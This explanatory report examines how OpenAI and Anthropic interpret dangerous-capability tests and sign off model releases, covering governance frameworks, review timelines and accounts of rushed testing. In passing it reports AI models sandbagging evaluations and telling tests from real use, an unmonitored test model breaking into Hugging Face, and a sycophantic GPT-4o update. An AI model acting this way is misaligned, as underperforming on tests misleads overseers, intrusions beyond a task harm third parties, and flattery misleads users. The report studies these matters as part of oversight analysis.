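# Human review and sign-off of AI capability findings before release

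## From test result to release decision

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, test new models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or break into computer networks. People then interpret the results and approve, restrict or refuse the release. OpenAI did this with a model called Astra in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, it paused internal work on Astra until stricter security controls were in place, because its own evaluations suggested the model might be dangerously good at hacking. Its staff gathered more evidence and ran more tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected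 systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level, and the company added stronger safeguards to the release.

Twenty-five days passed between the pause and the announcement. Some of that time went to tests and security work. People also spent some of it deciding what the tests meant, which is much harder to see from outside. A capability finding is their conclusion, drawn from tests and expert opinion, about whether a model can do something dangerous. Sign-off is the recorded decision by a named person or body to approve, restrict or refuse the release.

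### The chain of steps

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy the company used to judge Astra, covers the whole process from testing to release. This process depends on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. The policy sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

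1. Tests. Staff run a set of automated tests on every model that has a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold.
2. Written report. Staff compile the scores, along with anything odd that should affect how people read them, into a Capabilities Report.
3. Interpretation (human judgment). An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the report. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold or that it has not, or it can ask for a "deep dive": specialists probing the model by hand, laboratory studies, outside evaluators.
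4. Choice of safeguards (human judgment, plus a lot of engineering). Staff list the ways the harm could come about and pick measures against each, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its users or limiting who gets access. For each measure they also choose a way of testing it and a pass mark.
5. Recommendation (human judgment). The panel decides whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. It recommends release, further testing of the safeguards, or different release conditions.
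6. Approval (human judgment). A senior executive accepts the remaining risk or refuses to. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, staff also record why the remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undo that reasoning.
7. Release. The model goes out, and the company publishes its findings with it, as it undertook to do in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

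The tests and the report also involve some judgment, since somebody had to pick the tests and set the indicative thresholds, but they did so before they knew the results. Other developers use a similar order. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, found that published safety frameworks commonly call for a capability evaluation first, then safeguards, then an analysis of the remaining risk.

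The chain of reviews before release has grown longer since 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI no longer thought the framework fitted the systems it was building and had begun to rewrite it. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release, so a single model may now be reviewed more than once.

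### Why a score does not decide the matter

A capability threshold describes in words something that could happen in the world. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, is met if a model can give a novice with basic technical training "meaningful" help, compared with the tools available in 2021, towards creating a known biological or chemical threat. Evaluators can't test this directly, because that would mean having novices make weapons, so they use proxies. OpenAI tests whether a model can troubleshoot the laboratory processes involved, and whether it can use tools such as those for ordering materials online.

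Proxies can overstate a model's ability. Bengio and colleagues report that many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they claim to measure, partly because models find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions. They also cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. That study was about medical advice, not weapons, but it shows the same kind of gap between benchmark results and performance in real use.

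Tests can also miss abilities that a model has. Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out the best a model can do. OpenAI's testers use the strongest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds, meaning software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. Even so, the company treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on ability, since people keep finding better scaffolds after the test. Some models also underperform when tested, which researchers call sandbagging and have produced in experiments. Bengio and colleagues add that it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use. Underestimating a model can be dangerous. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained in Constantin's report that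 nobody was monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do.

High and low scores also differ as evidence, because most of these tests measure an ability that is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be dangerous. A model that cannot troubleshoot a standard laboratory procedure will not guide a novice through a whole weapons project, so a low score can support a rule-out, a judgment that the evidence shows the model to be below the threshold. A high score doesn't prove that the model has crossed the threshold, because it might still fail at other stages of the project. OpenAI likewise states in its governance framework that some evaluations can help rule out a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that the model has reached it.

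If a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, a low score does not by itself rule out a dangerous capability. Ruling it out also requires that the testers tried hard enough and that better elicitation could not close the remaining gap to the threshold, and no test result can establish this. This may be why, under the Preparedness Framework, the panel "may" conclude from low scores that a model is below the threshold but does not have to.

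When reviewers can't support the second claim, they can use precautionary classification, which means treating a model as above a threshold because they could not rule it out. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers did this in 2025, releasing models with extra safeguards after tests failed to rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The public learns more from such a classification about the limits of the tests than about the model. OpenAI's classification of Astra went further, because the company thought in August that the model might have reached the Critical level and by September believed that it had.

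Experts can read the same test result differently. Suppose a model scores 60% on a laboratory test with an indicative threshold of 50%. One reviewer might mark the result down because the questions resemble textbook material. Another might mark it up because the testers had only two weeks, while a determined attacker would have months. Both corrections are legitimate, but reviewers have no agreed way to weigh one against the other. More evidence helps only up to a point, because the outcome of expert probing depends heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use.

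Reviewers may also agree about the model but disagree about what to do. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, citing Axios, describes researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who think companies may have to restrict their most advanced systems, and others who question whether training of stronger ones should continue for now. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, so there is no outside body to settle either kind of dispute.

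### When judgment holds up a release

Deliberation delays a release only if no slower work is happening at the same time. Project planners use the term "critical path" for the chain of steps whose total length sets the finishing date, and shortening a step outside that chain doesn't make the project finish sooner.

In a hypothetical release, tests take 20 days, the report 4 and deliberation 7, so sign-off falls on day 31. Engineers start work on the safeguards on day 10, when early scores look high, and finish on day 35, so the release happens that day. If the panel halves its deliberation, sign-off moves to day 27.5, but the release still has to wait for the safeguards. The panel could also deliberate for four extra days without delaying the release.

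If the safeguards carry over from the previous model, sign-off becomes the last step and the release moves to day 31. Halving the deliberation would then bring the release forward by 3.5 days, or about 6% of the interval between releases for a company that releases a model every 56 days.

| Invented case | Sign-off | Safeguards ready | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| New safeguards, 7 days of deliberation | day 31 | day 35 | day 35 |
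| New safeguards, deliberation halved | day 27.5 | day 35 | day 35 |
| Safeguards carry over, 7 days of deliberation | day 31 | from the start | day 31 |
| Safeguards carry over, deliberation halved | day 27.5 | from the start | day 27.5 |
| New safeguards, panel orders a 10-day deep dive on day 31 | day 41 at the earliest | day 35 | day 41 at the earliest |

The last row, an unclear result, is the most concerning because the panel has to go back for more evidence, which takes far more time than faster meetings would save.

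Both starting assumptions have some basis in practice. OpenAI begins safeguard work when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for the formal finding, and it expects most releases to need few new safeguards. Deliberation is therefore more likely to determine the release date of a routine update, while safeguard work is more likely to determine that of a model that crosses a new threshold. Events in the summer of 2026 fit the second pattern. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with their workloads until the new requirements were met. She was talking about training runs, so her remark is only indirect evidence about release dates.

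The example assumes that the panel can approve safeguards before the engineers finish them, so it understates how much deliberation can delay a release. If the panel insists on seeing the finished safeguards and needs four days to review them, the release slips from day 35 to day 39. The review is then on the critical path however long the engineering took, and halving it would save two days.

Faster testing also makes human deliberation a larger share of the time to sign-off. OpenAI says it relies on automated tests partly because of more frequent releases. If the tests in the example take 5 days instead of 20, with safeguards carried over, sign-off falls on day 16. Deliberation still takes 7 days, but its share of the total rises from 23% to 44%.

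So far there has been only one model. With several, there is also a queue. A panel that needs 7 days per model is occupied half the time if models arrive every 14 days. If they arrive faster than every 7, it falls steadily behind: with a new model every 5 days, each one waits 2 days longer than the one before, and the tenth waits 18 days before anybody opens its report. Trouble starts well before that limit if arrivals are irregular. For models that arrive at random, with an average gap of $T$ days and a fixed review time of $s$ days, standard queueing theory gives the average wait as

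$$W = \frac{s^2}{2(T-s)}$$

With $s = 7$, the average wait is 3.5 days when models arrive every 14 days on average, and 24.5 days when they arrive every 8. Developers schedule their launches, so real arrivals are less random than this, but a panel with almost no spare time will still fall behind whenever two models arrive together.

Public launches also undercount the arrivals. The Preparedness Framework covers some systems that only employees will use, and significant changes to existing models, such as allowing customers to fine-tune them. Add a separate review at each stage of a model's life, and a panel that looks half idle from outside may be full. (Some of those reviews are presumably short.)

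### Rubber stamps

A company whose panel can't keep up may add reviewers, release less often, or let the panel spend less time on each model. The last option is the cheapest, but reviewers may then sign off regardless of the evidence.

This claim is hard to check because it concerns what would have happened with different evidence. A rubber-stamping panel would approve ten models in a row, but so would a careful panel that reviewed ten harmless ones. A quick decision is also weak evidence, because a model far below every indicative threshold may need only a short meeting. A refusal is more informative. In its November account, OpenAI gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards, and accepts that its new requirements slow releases down. The reason rests on the company's own word, but the case does suggest that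 its process could end in something other than approval.

Wrongly approving a release and wrongly blocking one can both do harm, so reviewers should not deliberate endlessly or approve automatically. It is unclear whether they can decide faster and still be able to refuse a release. Writing down before the tests what will follow from each result might help.

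## What the companies' written procedures say

OpenAI and Anthropic have published the procedures they promise to follow when judging what a model can do and deciding whether to release it. These documents state who has the authority to decide and who can object, but they can't show whether anyone has used that authority or how long a real decision took.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and the company began rewriting it in August 2026. OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, which it later assigned to Astra.

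Anthropic has changed its procedure more. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, staff wrote a report on each model that needed full testing, and the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who oversees compliance with the policy, decided what to do about it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an external body, also received the reports. Version 3, a complete rewrite, took effect in February 2026, and Anthropic had amended it four times by July. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, puts most of the review into Risk Reports, which cover many models at once.

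| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the review | each covered release | each model that needs full testing | all public models and some internal ones |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | staff and outside experts | staff and, usually, outside experts |
| Who decides | CEO or a delegate | CEO and RSO | CEO and RSO |
| Stated power to block or reverse | board | none beyond the deciders | board and Trust, in one situation |
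| Time limit for the decision | none | "ideally" about a month, including tests | none |
| Rule for a split between deciders | not needed, since one person decides | none | none |

### OpenAI's advisory panel

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is made up of leaders from several parts of the company. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, appoints its members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. The same person appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs, so the group can make a recommendation even when its members disagree. Advising the person who appoints them gives members direct access to the company's top leadership, but a member who keeps recommending delay needs that person's goodwill to be reappointed.

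Before anyone tests a model, the SAG approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI bases its capability thresholds on them. Once the test results are in, the SAG can ask outside specialists for an independent opinion on the evidence. Under the framework, the SAG should also make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk.

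OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only gives advice on release. The CEO or a delegate makes every final decision and can do so without the group's participation. OpenAI says the SAG has no ability to "filibuster", meaning it cannot block a decision by prolonging the discussion.

Suppose OpenAI plans a release for Friday, and on Wednesday the SAG asks for ten more days of expert testing. The CEO can wait, or can decide on Friday using the available evidence. The clause doesn't make approval automatic when the SAG is late, because someone still has to decide. OpenAI also promises not to release a model at the High level until its safeguards reduce the risk enough. But a CEO who went ahead on Friday would be judging those safeguards without the SAG, whose job is to assess them.

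The clause makes sense because a panel that could delay forever could veto a release simply by not finishing its review, without having to argue that the release was dangerous. The clause also means that the panel can't insist on time to think. It can ask for more evidence, but the CEO decides whether to wait for it.

The board sits above the CEO and may reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports. The framework doesn't require the committee to see a decision before the release, so a reversal could come afterwards. A late reversal might be good enough for a model on OpenAI's own servers, since the company could withdraw it. It would be little use if OpenAI had released the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because people could keep their copies.

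OpenAI also has a fast track for emergencies. In rare cases when a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, for instance because researchers learn something new about a model's safety, the company can ask the SAG to process the report urgently. The chair should also coordinate any immediate reaction with the CEO, so the company can act before the SAG has finished. The framework sets no deadline for the fast track and does not offer it to product teams that are only short of time.

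Some releases don't need a new review. OpenAI's framework covers a new or updated deployment only if it has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report doesn't address. Suppose OpenAI has classified a model as High in biology, and the SAG has accepted its safeguards. A small update that stays at High, with the same safeguards and the same kind of access, could go out under the existing report. If OpenAI then wanted to let customers fine-tune the model, that report might not cover the added risks, in which case the change would need a new review. Smaller models distilled from one that fell below the High threshold also don't ordinarily need extra safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to suspect a significant jump in ability.

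The exemption keeps routine updates out of the SAG's queue, which is probably the largest time saving in the framework. However, someone must first judge that an update has no plausible chance of reaching a new threshold. The SAG settles ambiguous cases, but OpenAI doesn't say who decides that a case is clear enough to skip the SAG. A mistake there would be hard to notice, because the SAG would never see the case.

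OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework keeps this chain of command and refers to the earlier document for details. It adds an overseer in Europe, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, and covers smaller disasters. The Preparedness Framework deals with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, which OpenAI thinks it can often handle better by monitoring models after release than by testing them beforehand. Staff must therefore judge some models against two definitions of serious harm, although the categories overlap and much of the evidence will be the same.

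### Anthropic's two deciders

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model needed full testing once it was "notably more capable" than the last one tested. Anthropic defined this as either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements made after training. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order full testing at any time.

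Staff then wrote a Capability Report arguing that the model was far enough below the thresholds. The CEO and the RSO decided whether the argument succeeded. If not, Anthropic would fall back on precautionary classification and strengthen its safeguards. If the two executives chose to release the model, they had to share their decision and the report with the board and the Trust "before moving forward", but the policy did not require either body's approval.

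Anthropic also collected feedback on these reports from staff and outside experts. The feedback was generally meant to improve the company's methods for next time, so it could arrive after the decision. On high-stakes issues, however, Anthropic said the two executives would "likely" ask for comments before deciding.

Version 3 changed the order of these steps. Anthropic (2026) said one aim of the rewrite was to make its decision-making more transparent and accountable. Version 3.4 furthers that aim by having staff comment on a draft Risk Report before the CEO and the RSO approve it, so an employee who finds a flaw can still affect the outcome. But the board and the Trust now hear of the decision "promptly" after approval, which is less transparent than the earlier practice of telling them before the company acted.

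Anthropic needs explicit approval from both the board and the Trust only when its argument for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the claim that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. Either body can then stop the plan by withholding approval. This is a useful check because an executive under commercial pressure might accept that argument too readily.

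If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The change doesn't need extra approval from OpenAI's board. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI made the announcement, but they would find it much harder to check the company's own judgment about overall risk.

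Anthropic's procedure is less detailed for releases between two Risk Reports. If a new model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must publish a separate analysis when it releases the model. If it judges that the model is not significantly more capable, it can wait for the next Risk Report. Anthropic sets out steps for drafting, giving feedback on and approving Risk Reports, but no equivalent steps for the separate analyses, leaving only the RSO's general duty to approve relevant development and deployment decisions.

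A model released the day after a Risk Report's coverage date could be public for about seven months before a Risk Report has to cover it. Each report covers the public models that exist on a chosen coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. For models used only inside the company, the next report must discuss whether certain past deployment decisions still seem reasonable. This may improve later decisions, but it happens after the models are already in use.

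External review of a Risk Report is compulsory only when the report covers a "highly capable" model, one that Anthropic concludes could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and the public version also omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Since an amendment in April 2026, the Trust can also request a review in other cases, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information, but they can't block a release.

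According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026), the outside evaluation organisation METR questioned the methodology of a Risk Report, presumably Anthropic's, but affirmed that the risk was low. That leaves the company to decide whether the faults in the method matter.

The power to refuse a release also sits mostly with the executives. Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, but version 3 makes only narrower, conditional promises of delay, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company can still choose to pause, as it made explicit in an April 2026 amendment. It did so in November, when CEO Dario Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced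 AI models to improve safety*.

### What the deadlines cover

Both companies set themselves deadlines, but few of these apply to the judgment on which a release depends.

| Document | Time allowed | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | about a month, "ideally" | tests and capability decision, once a model is notably more capable |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | 3 to 6 months | publication of the next Risk Report |
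| Anthropic, version 3.4 | 30 days | publication of an analysis, after finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | 1 week, then 30 days | delivery of a report to external reviewers, then their comments |
| OpenAI, governance framework | every 6 months | decision on whether to update the safety report on its most capable models |
| OpenAI, governance framework | 30 days | publication of material changes to the framework |
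| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 1 year | review of the framework itself |

Only the first deadline covers the decision about what a new model can do. Anthropic no longer has that deadline, and missing it had no stated consequence. The one-month limit included testing, so any delay in the tests left less time for judgment. The hypothetical release described earlier, with sign-off on day 31, would have just about met it. If its tests had taken a week longer, the executives would have had to decide almost as soon as they received the report, or miss the deadline.

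The time limits for external reviewers don't delay a release, because external review can run alongside the internal process or follow it. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days of receipt. Comments could arrive 37 days after the board received the report, and the CEO and the RSO have ordinarily approved it before then. Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing external reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, and that it may require this later. If it did, reviewers would have a better chance of changing the outcome, but the 30 days allowed for their comments could delay a release.

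Under an exception to its six-monthly check, OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This saves staff from writing a report that will soon be out of date. It also means that when releases come quickly, staff may move on to the next model without reconsidering the last.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework suggests time targets for some human safety work, but none for the SAG's reviews. To show that its safeguards work, OpenAI might use response-time targets for the staff who monitor for misuse, or measure how long they take to fix a newly discovered way around the safeguards. A monitor who responds late lets harm continue, while a SAG review that finishes late usually just delays a product. A maximum review time would protect the launch date, but reviewers would need a minimum to protect the quality of their judgment, and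 neither company promises them one.

Anthropic's experience suggests why a company might avoid tight deadlines. The first version of its policy required it to evaluate its models every three months. In its record of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it finished one round three days late, but said the delay had let staff draw out the model's abilities better. The company then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had pushed teams towards frequent evaluations rather than thorough ones. In July 2026 it made a similar change to Risk Reports, introducing the 30-day gap between coverage date and publication partly so that authors would not have to add very recent developments at short notice.

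Both changes concerned testing and writing, not deliberation, and the explanations come from the company that had missed the deadline. The changes still show how a company can extend a voluntary deadline. The CEO and the RSO, who are bound by the deadline, can propose changing it, and the board approves changes after consulting the Trust. Anthropic's account covers only the quality of its evaluations, so it doesn't establish whether a longer deadline led to better decisions.

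### When the deciders disagree

OpenAI settles disagreements by rank. The chair can settle a dispute within the SAG, the CEO or delegate can overrule the SAG, and the board can overrule the CEO. This lets the company reach a decision even when the evidence is unclear, but it doesn't make the decision more likely to be right, since the person with the final word may not be the one who understands the tests best.

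Anthropic has no such order for its two decision-makers. The CEO and the RSO approve a Risk Report together, and Anthropic doesn't explain what happens if they disagree about going ahead. The RSO's duties include approving deployment decisions, which suggests that a release needs approval from both. But the RSO is a member of staff, and a CEO would normally expect to prevail over a staff member. Version 2.2 of the policy didn't settle the matter either, because Anthropic said only that it would follow the judgment of the RSO "or" the CEO where the wording was unintentionally ambiguous.

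The RSO also makes judgment calls on how to interpret the policy, which could include whether marginal risk played a "major role" in a decision, and therefore whether the board and the Trust must approve it. An RSO who wanted to avoid their scrutiny would have some room to do so. The rule on redactions leaves less room for this, because the RSO, the CEO, the board or the Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted without the others' agreement.

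Both companies' current policies therefore name who decides but set no time limit for the decision. The further complaint, that published procedures don't explain what happens in a disagreement, applies to Anthropic but not to OpenAI. Two companies are too few to show what is normal across the industry.

Employees have some ways of noticing when somebody has overruled an objection. Anthropic promises to share the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and it lets staff report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. At least one board member must receive any complaint about the RSO. OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information.

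OpenAI commits to publishing its reasons for releasing a major model, but not the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group. Readers may therefore not know whether the group agreed, objected or was still waiting for more evidence when the CEO decided.

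## How long sign-off has taken

No developer is known to have published how many hours or days its reviewers spent deciding on a release. The figures companies publish mostly cover other work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards released with that model, gives a figure of more than 700,000 hours of chip time spent searching automatically for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Ten thousand chips running at once would take 70 hours to do this, so the figure doesn't show how many days the search took. It also leaves out the time people spent reading the results.

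Two published times involve human judgment, though not about a public release. Anthropic set aside 24 hours for a safety review of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, before most of its staff could use it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the review was meant to provide assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. The 24 hours presumably included running tests as well as considering the results.

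The other limit is much shorter. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives staff 30 minutes to respond to a highest-priority alert from the company's monitoring software about a model in training or testing. If they can't establish in that time that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI has set no such default for when the SAG hasn't reached a decision in its reviews.

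### Gaps between releases

Release dates are public, so the gaps between them are the easiest evidence to collect.

| OpenAI model | Release date | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |

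The average gap is 53 days. The last date marks only the start of Astra's release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first and that paying ChatGPT customers would get it "in the coming days".

Anthropic released models more often. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, 73 days after Opus 4.5, and Sonnet 4.6 followed 12 days later. After another 49 days, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it gave only to a small number of partners, and 9 days after that it released Opus 4.7. By 1 September it had also released Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, for a total of at least eight releases in 208 days, or about one a month.

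These gaps limit review time only if a company reviews one model at a time. The average review then can't be longer than the average gap, or models start to queue, as in the earlier example. For OpenAI's panel, that would have been a loose limit of at most 53 days per main model. Anthropic's reviews almost certainly overlapped, because a review of Opus 4.7 that began only after the Mythos Preview announcement would have had nine days for everything, including the tests.

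The gaps also don't give a minimum for how long sign-off took, because a panel could decide in an afternoon while the company waits weeks for safeguards, computing capacity or an answer from a government.

The gaps between releases reveal little about how long sign-off took. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections, yet Astra came out 56 days after its predecessor, the same gap as for GPT-5.3-Codex. If an announced delay didn't noticeably lengthen the gap, a few extra days of deliberation won't either.

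### Dates in the system cards

Measuring review time would require at least three dates for each model: when the company fixed the final checkpoint (the saved version it releases), when tests on that checkpoint ended, and when someone approved the release. Developers include some dates and durations in their system cards.

| Model | Date or duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 and 26 January 2026 | Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, received early checkpoints |
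| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 working days | UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, tested an early version |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 February 2026 | Anthropic published a separate report on sabotage risk, five days after release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 hours | Anthropic reviewed the model before wide internal use |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Internal use began, 42 days before the announcement |
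| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | OpenAI released the model and its card |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | OpenAI released the model and its card |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9, 22 and 29 September 2026 | OpenAI corrected the card and added to it |

None of these is the date of a final checkpoint, the end of the tests or an approval. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* comes closest to a full account of the decision, but it gives only the order of the steps, without dates. They followed the order in Anthropic's earlier policy, starting with a capability report and ending with a decision by the CEO and the RSO. Between the two, an internal team gave two rounds of criticism and Anthropic consulted outside experts.

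The evaluator Apollo received its first checkpoint of Anthropic's model 12 days before the release. It found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model's output often included remarks that it was being tested, which made good behaviour hard to interpret. Apollo thought better experiments would take a significant amount of time. It gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model without one.

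Anthropic may have deliberated for longer than the 12 days, since its staff had been testing versions of the model throughout training. The late publication of the sabotage report is also weak evidence of haste, because Anthropic said the report was already prepared when the model came out.

Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. The company wrote that late in the evaluation it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do. A shorter process might have missed them, depending on how late Anthropic found them.

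Anthropic also noted that its scaling policy did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview to partners. It made that choice because of what it had learned about the model's hacking ability. So even a date for the RSO's determination might not show when the company decided who would get the model.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after evaluations over the previous few days, it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. That was a decision to take precautions, and the release decision came later.

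### Accounts of haste

People inside and outside the companies have complained of hurried releases since 2024. Most of the complaints concern testing.

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. One person told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

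Anthropic's late round of evaluations, which it admitted to in the same year, fits a different pattern, since there the testers got more time.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's safety testing had shrunk from months to days, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recalled. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the newspaper also reported that testers got less than a week for one upcoming major model. Its sources alleged that OpenAI ran many safety tests on earlier versions of models rather than the versions it released. OpenAI disputed that it was compromising on safety. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the Financial Times that automated tests had saved time and that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

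Automation is a reasonable answer to a complaint about testing, because a program can grade overnight thousands of responses that would have taken people weeks. But people still have to work out what the grades mean, and Heidecke's reply doesn't show whether they have as much time for that as they did before.

Whether the complaint about testing earlier versions applies depends on which other versions a company tests. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6, including the final candidate, and based its capability assessment on the highest score any of them achieved. Unlike testing only early versions, this protects against a weak early version making the released model look safer than it is.

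Obsolete quotes an OpenAI employee who boasted in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o was "the quickest we've shipped" to the main version of that model. Days later the company withdrew recent updates because they had made the model affirm almost anything users told it. A longer capability review might well have missed this sycophancy, since it was not a dangerous capability.

By 2026 some of the evidence came from the companies themselves. Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4.6 card that staff had used the model to debug its own evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". It warned that teams with tight deadlines may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous hidden goals. However, some of the results behind that finding presumably passed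 through the same software. Reviewers who are short of time are also less likely to check the analysis by hand.

Opus 4.7 followed in April. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the system card's alignment section, which covers whether the model behaves as intended, and asked for a review. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* quotes the review, including a remark that the assessment "was assembled under real time pressure". Anthropic published the remark and broadly agreed with it, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. That agreement matters because a language model knows about its developer's schedule only from what people show it, so the remark alone would be weak evidence.

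Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards at length, said in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* that outside testers needed more than a few days. He also argued that Anthropic's tests had become too easy for its models and that the company was proceeding on "vibes". If he is right about the tests, more time would help only if staff used it to build harder ones.

None of these accounts includes how long a panel or an executive took to decide. The Opus 4.7 remark is the closest, because it is about an assessment that people wrote and interpreted, but that work came before approval.

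### A generation every four weeks

OpenAI has described a pace of development at which its own oversight might fail. A model can reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework by being a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI calls a leading indicator. It can also reach the threshold by causing a generational improvement in one-fifth of the calendar time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months, which is a lagging indicator. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generational improvement, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace.

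The definition implies that a generation took about 20 weeks (140 days) in 2024 and would take one-fifth of that, or four weeks (28 days), at the Critical pace. OpenAI wrote that such an acceleration could make new capabilities and risks emerge so fast that its "current oversight practices are insufficient" to identify and mitigate them.

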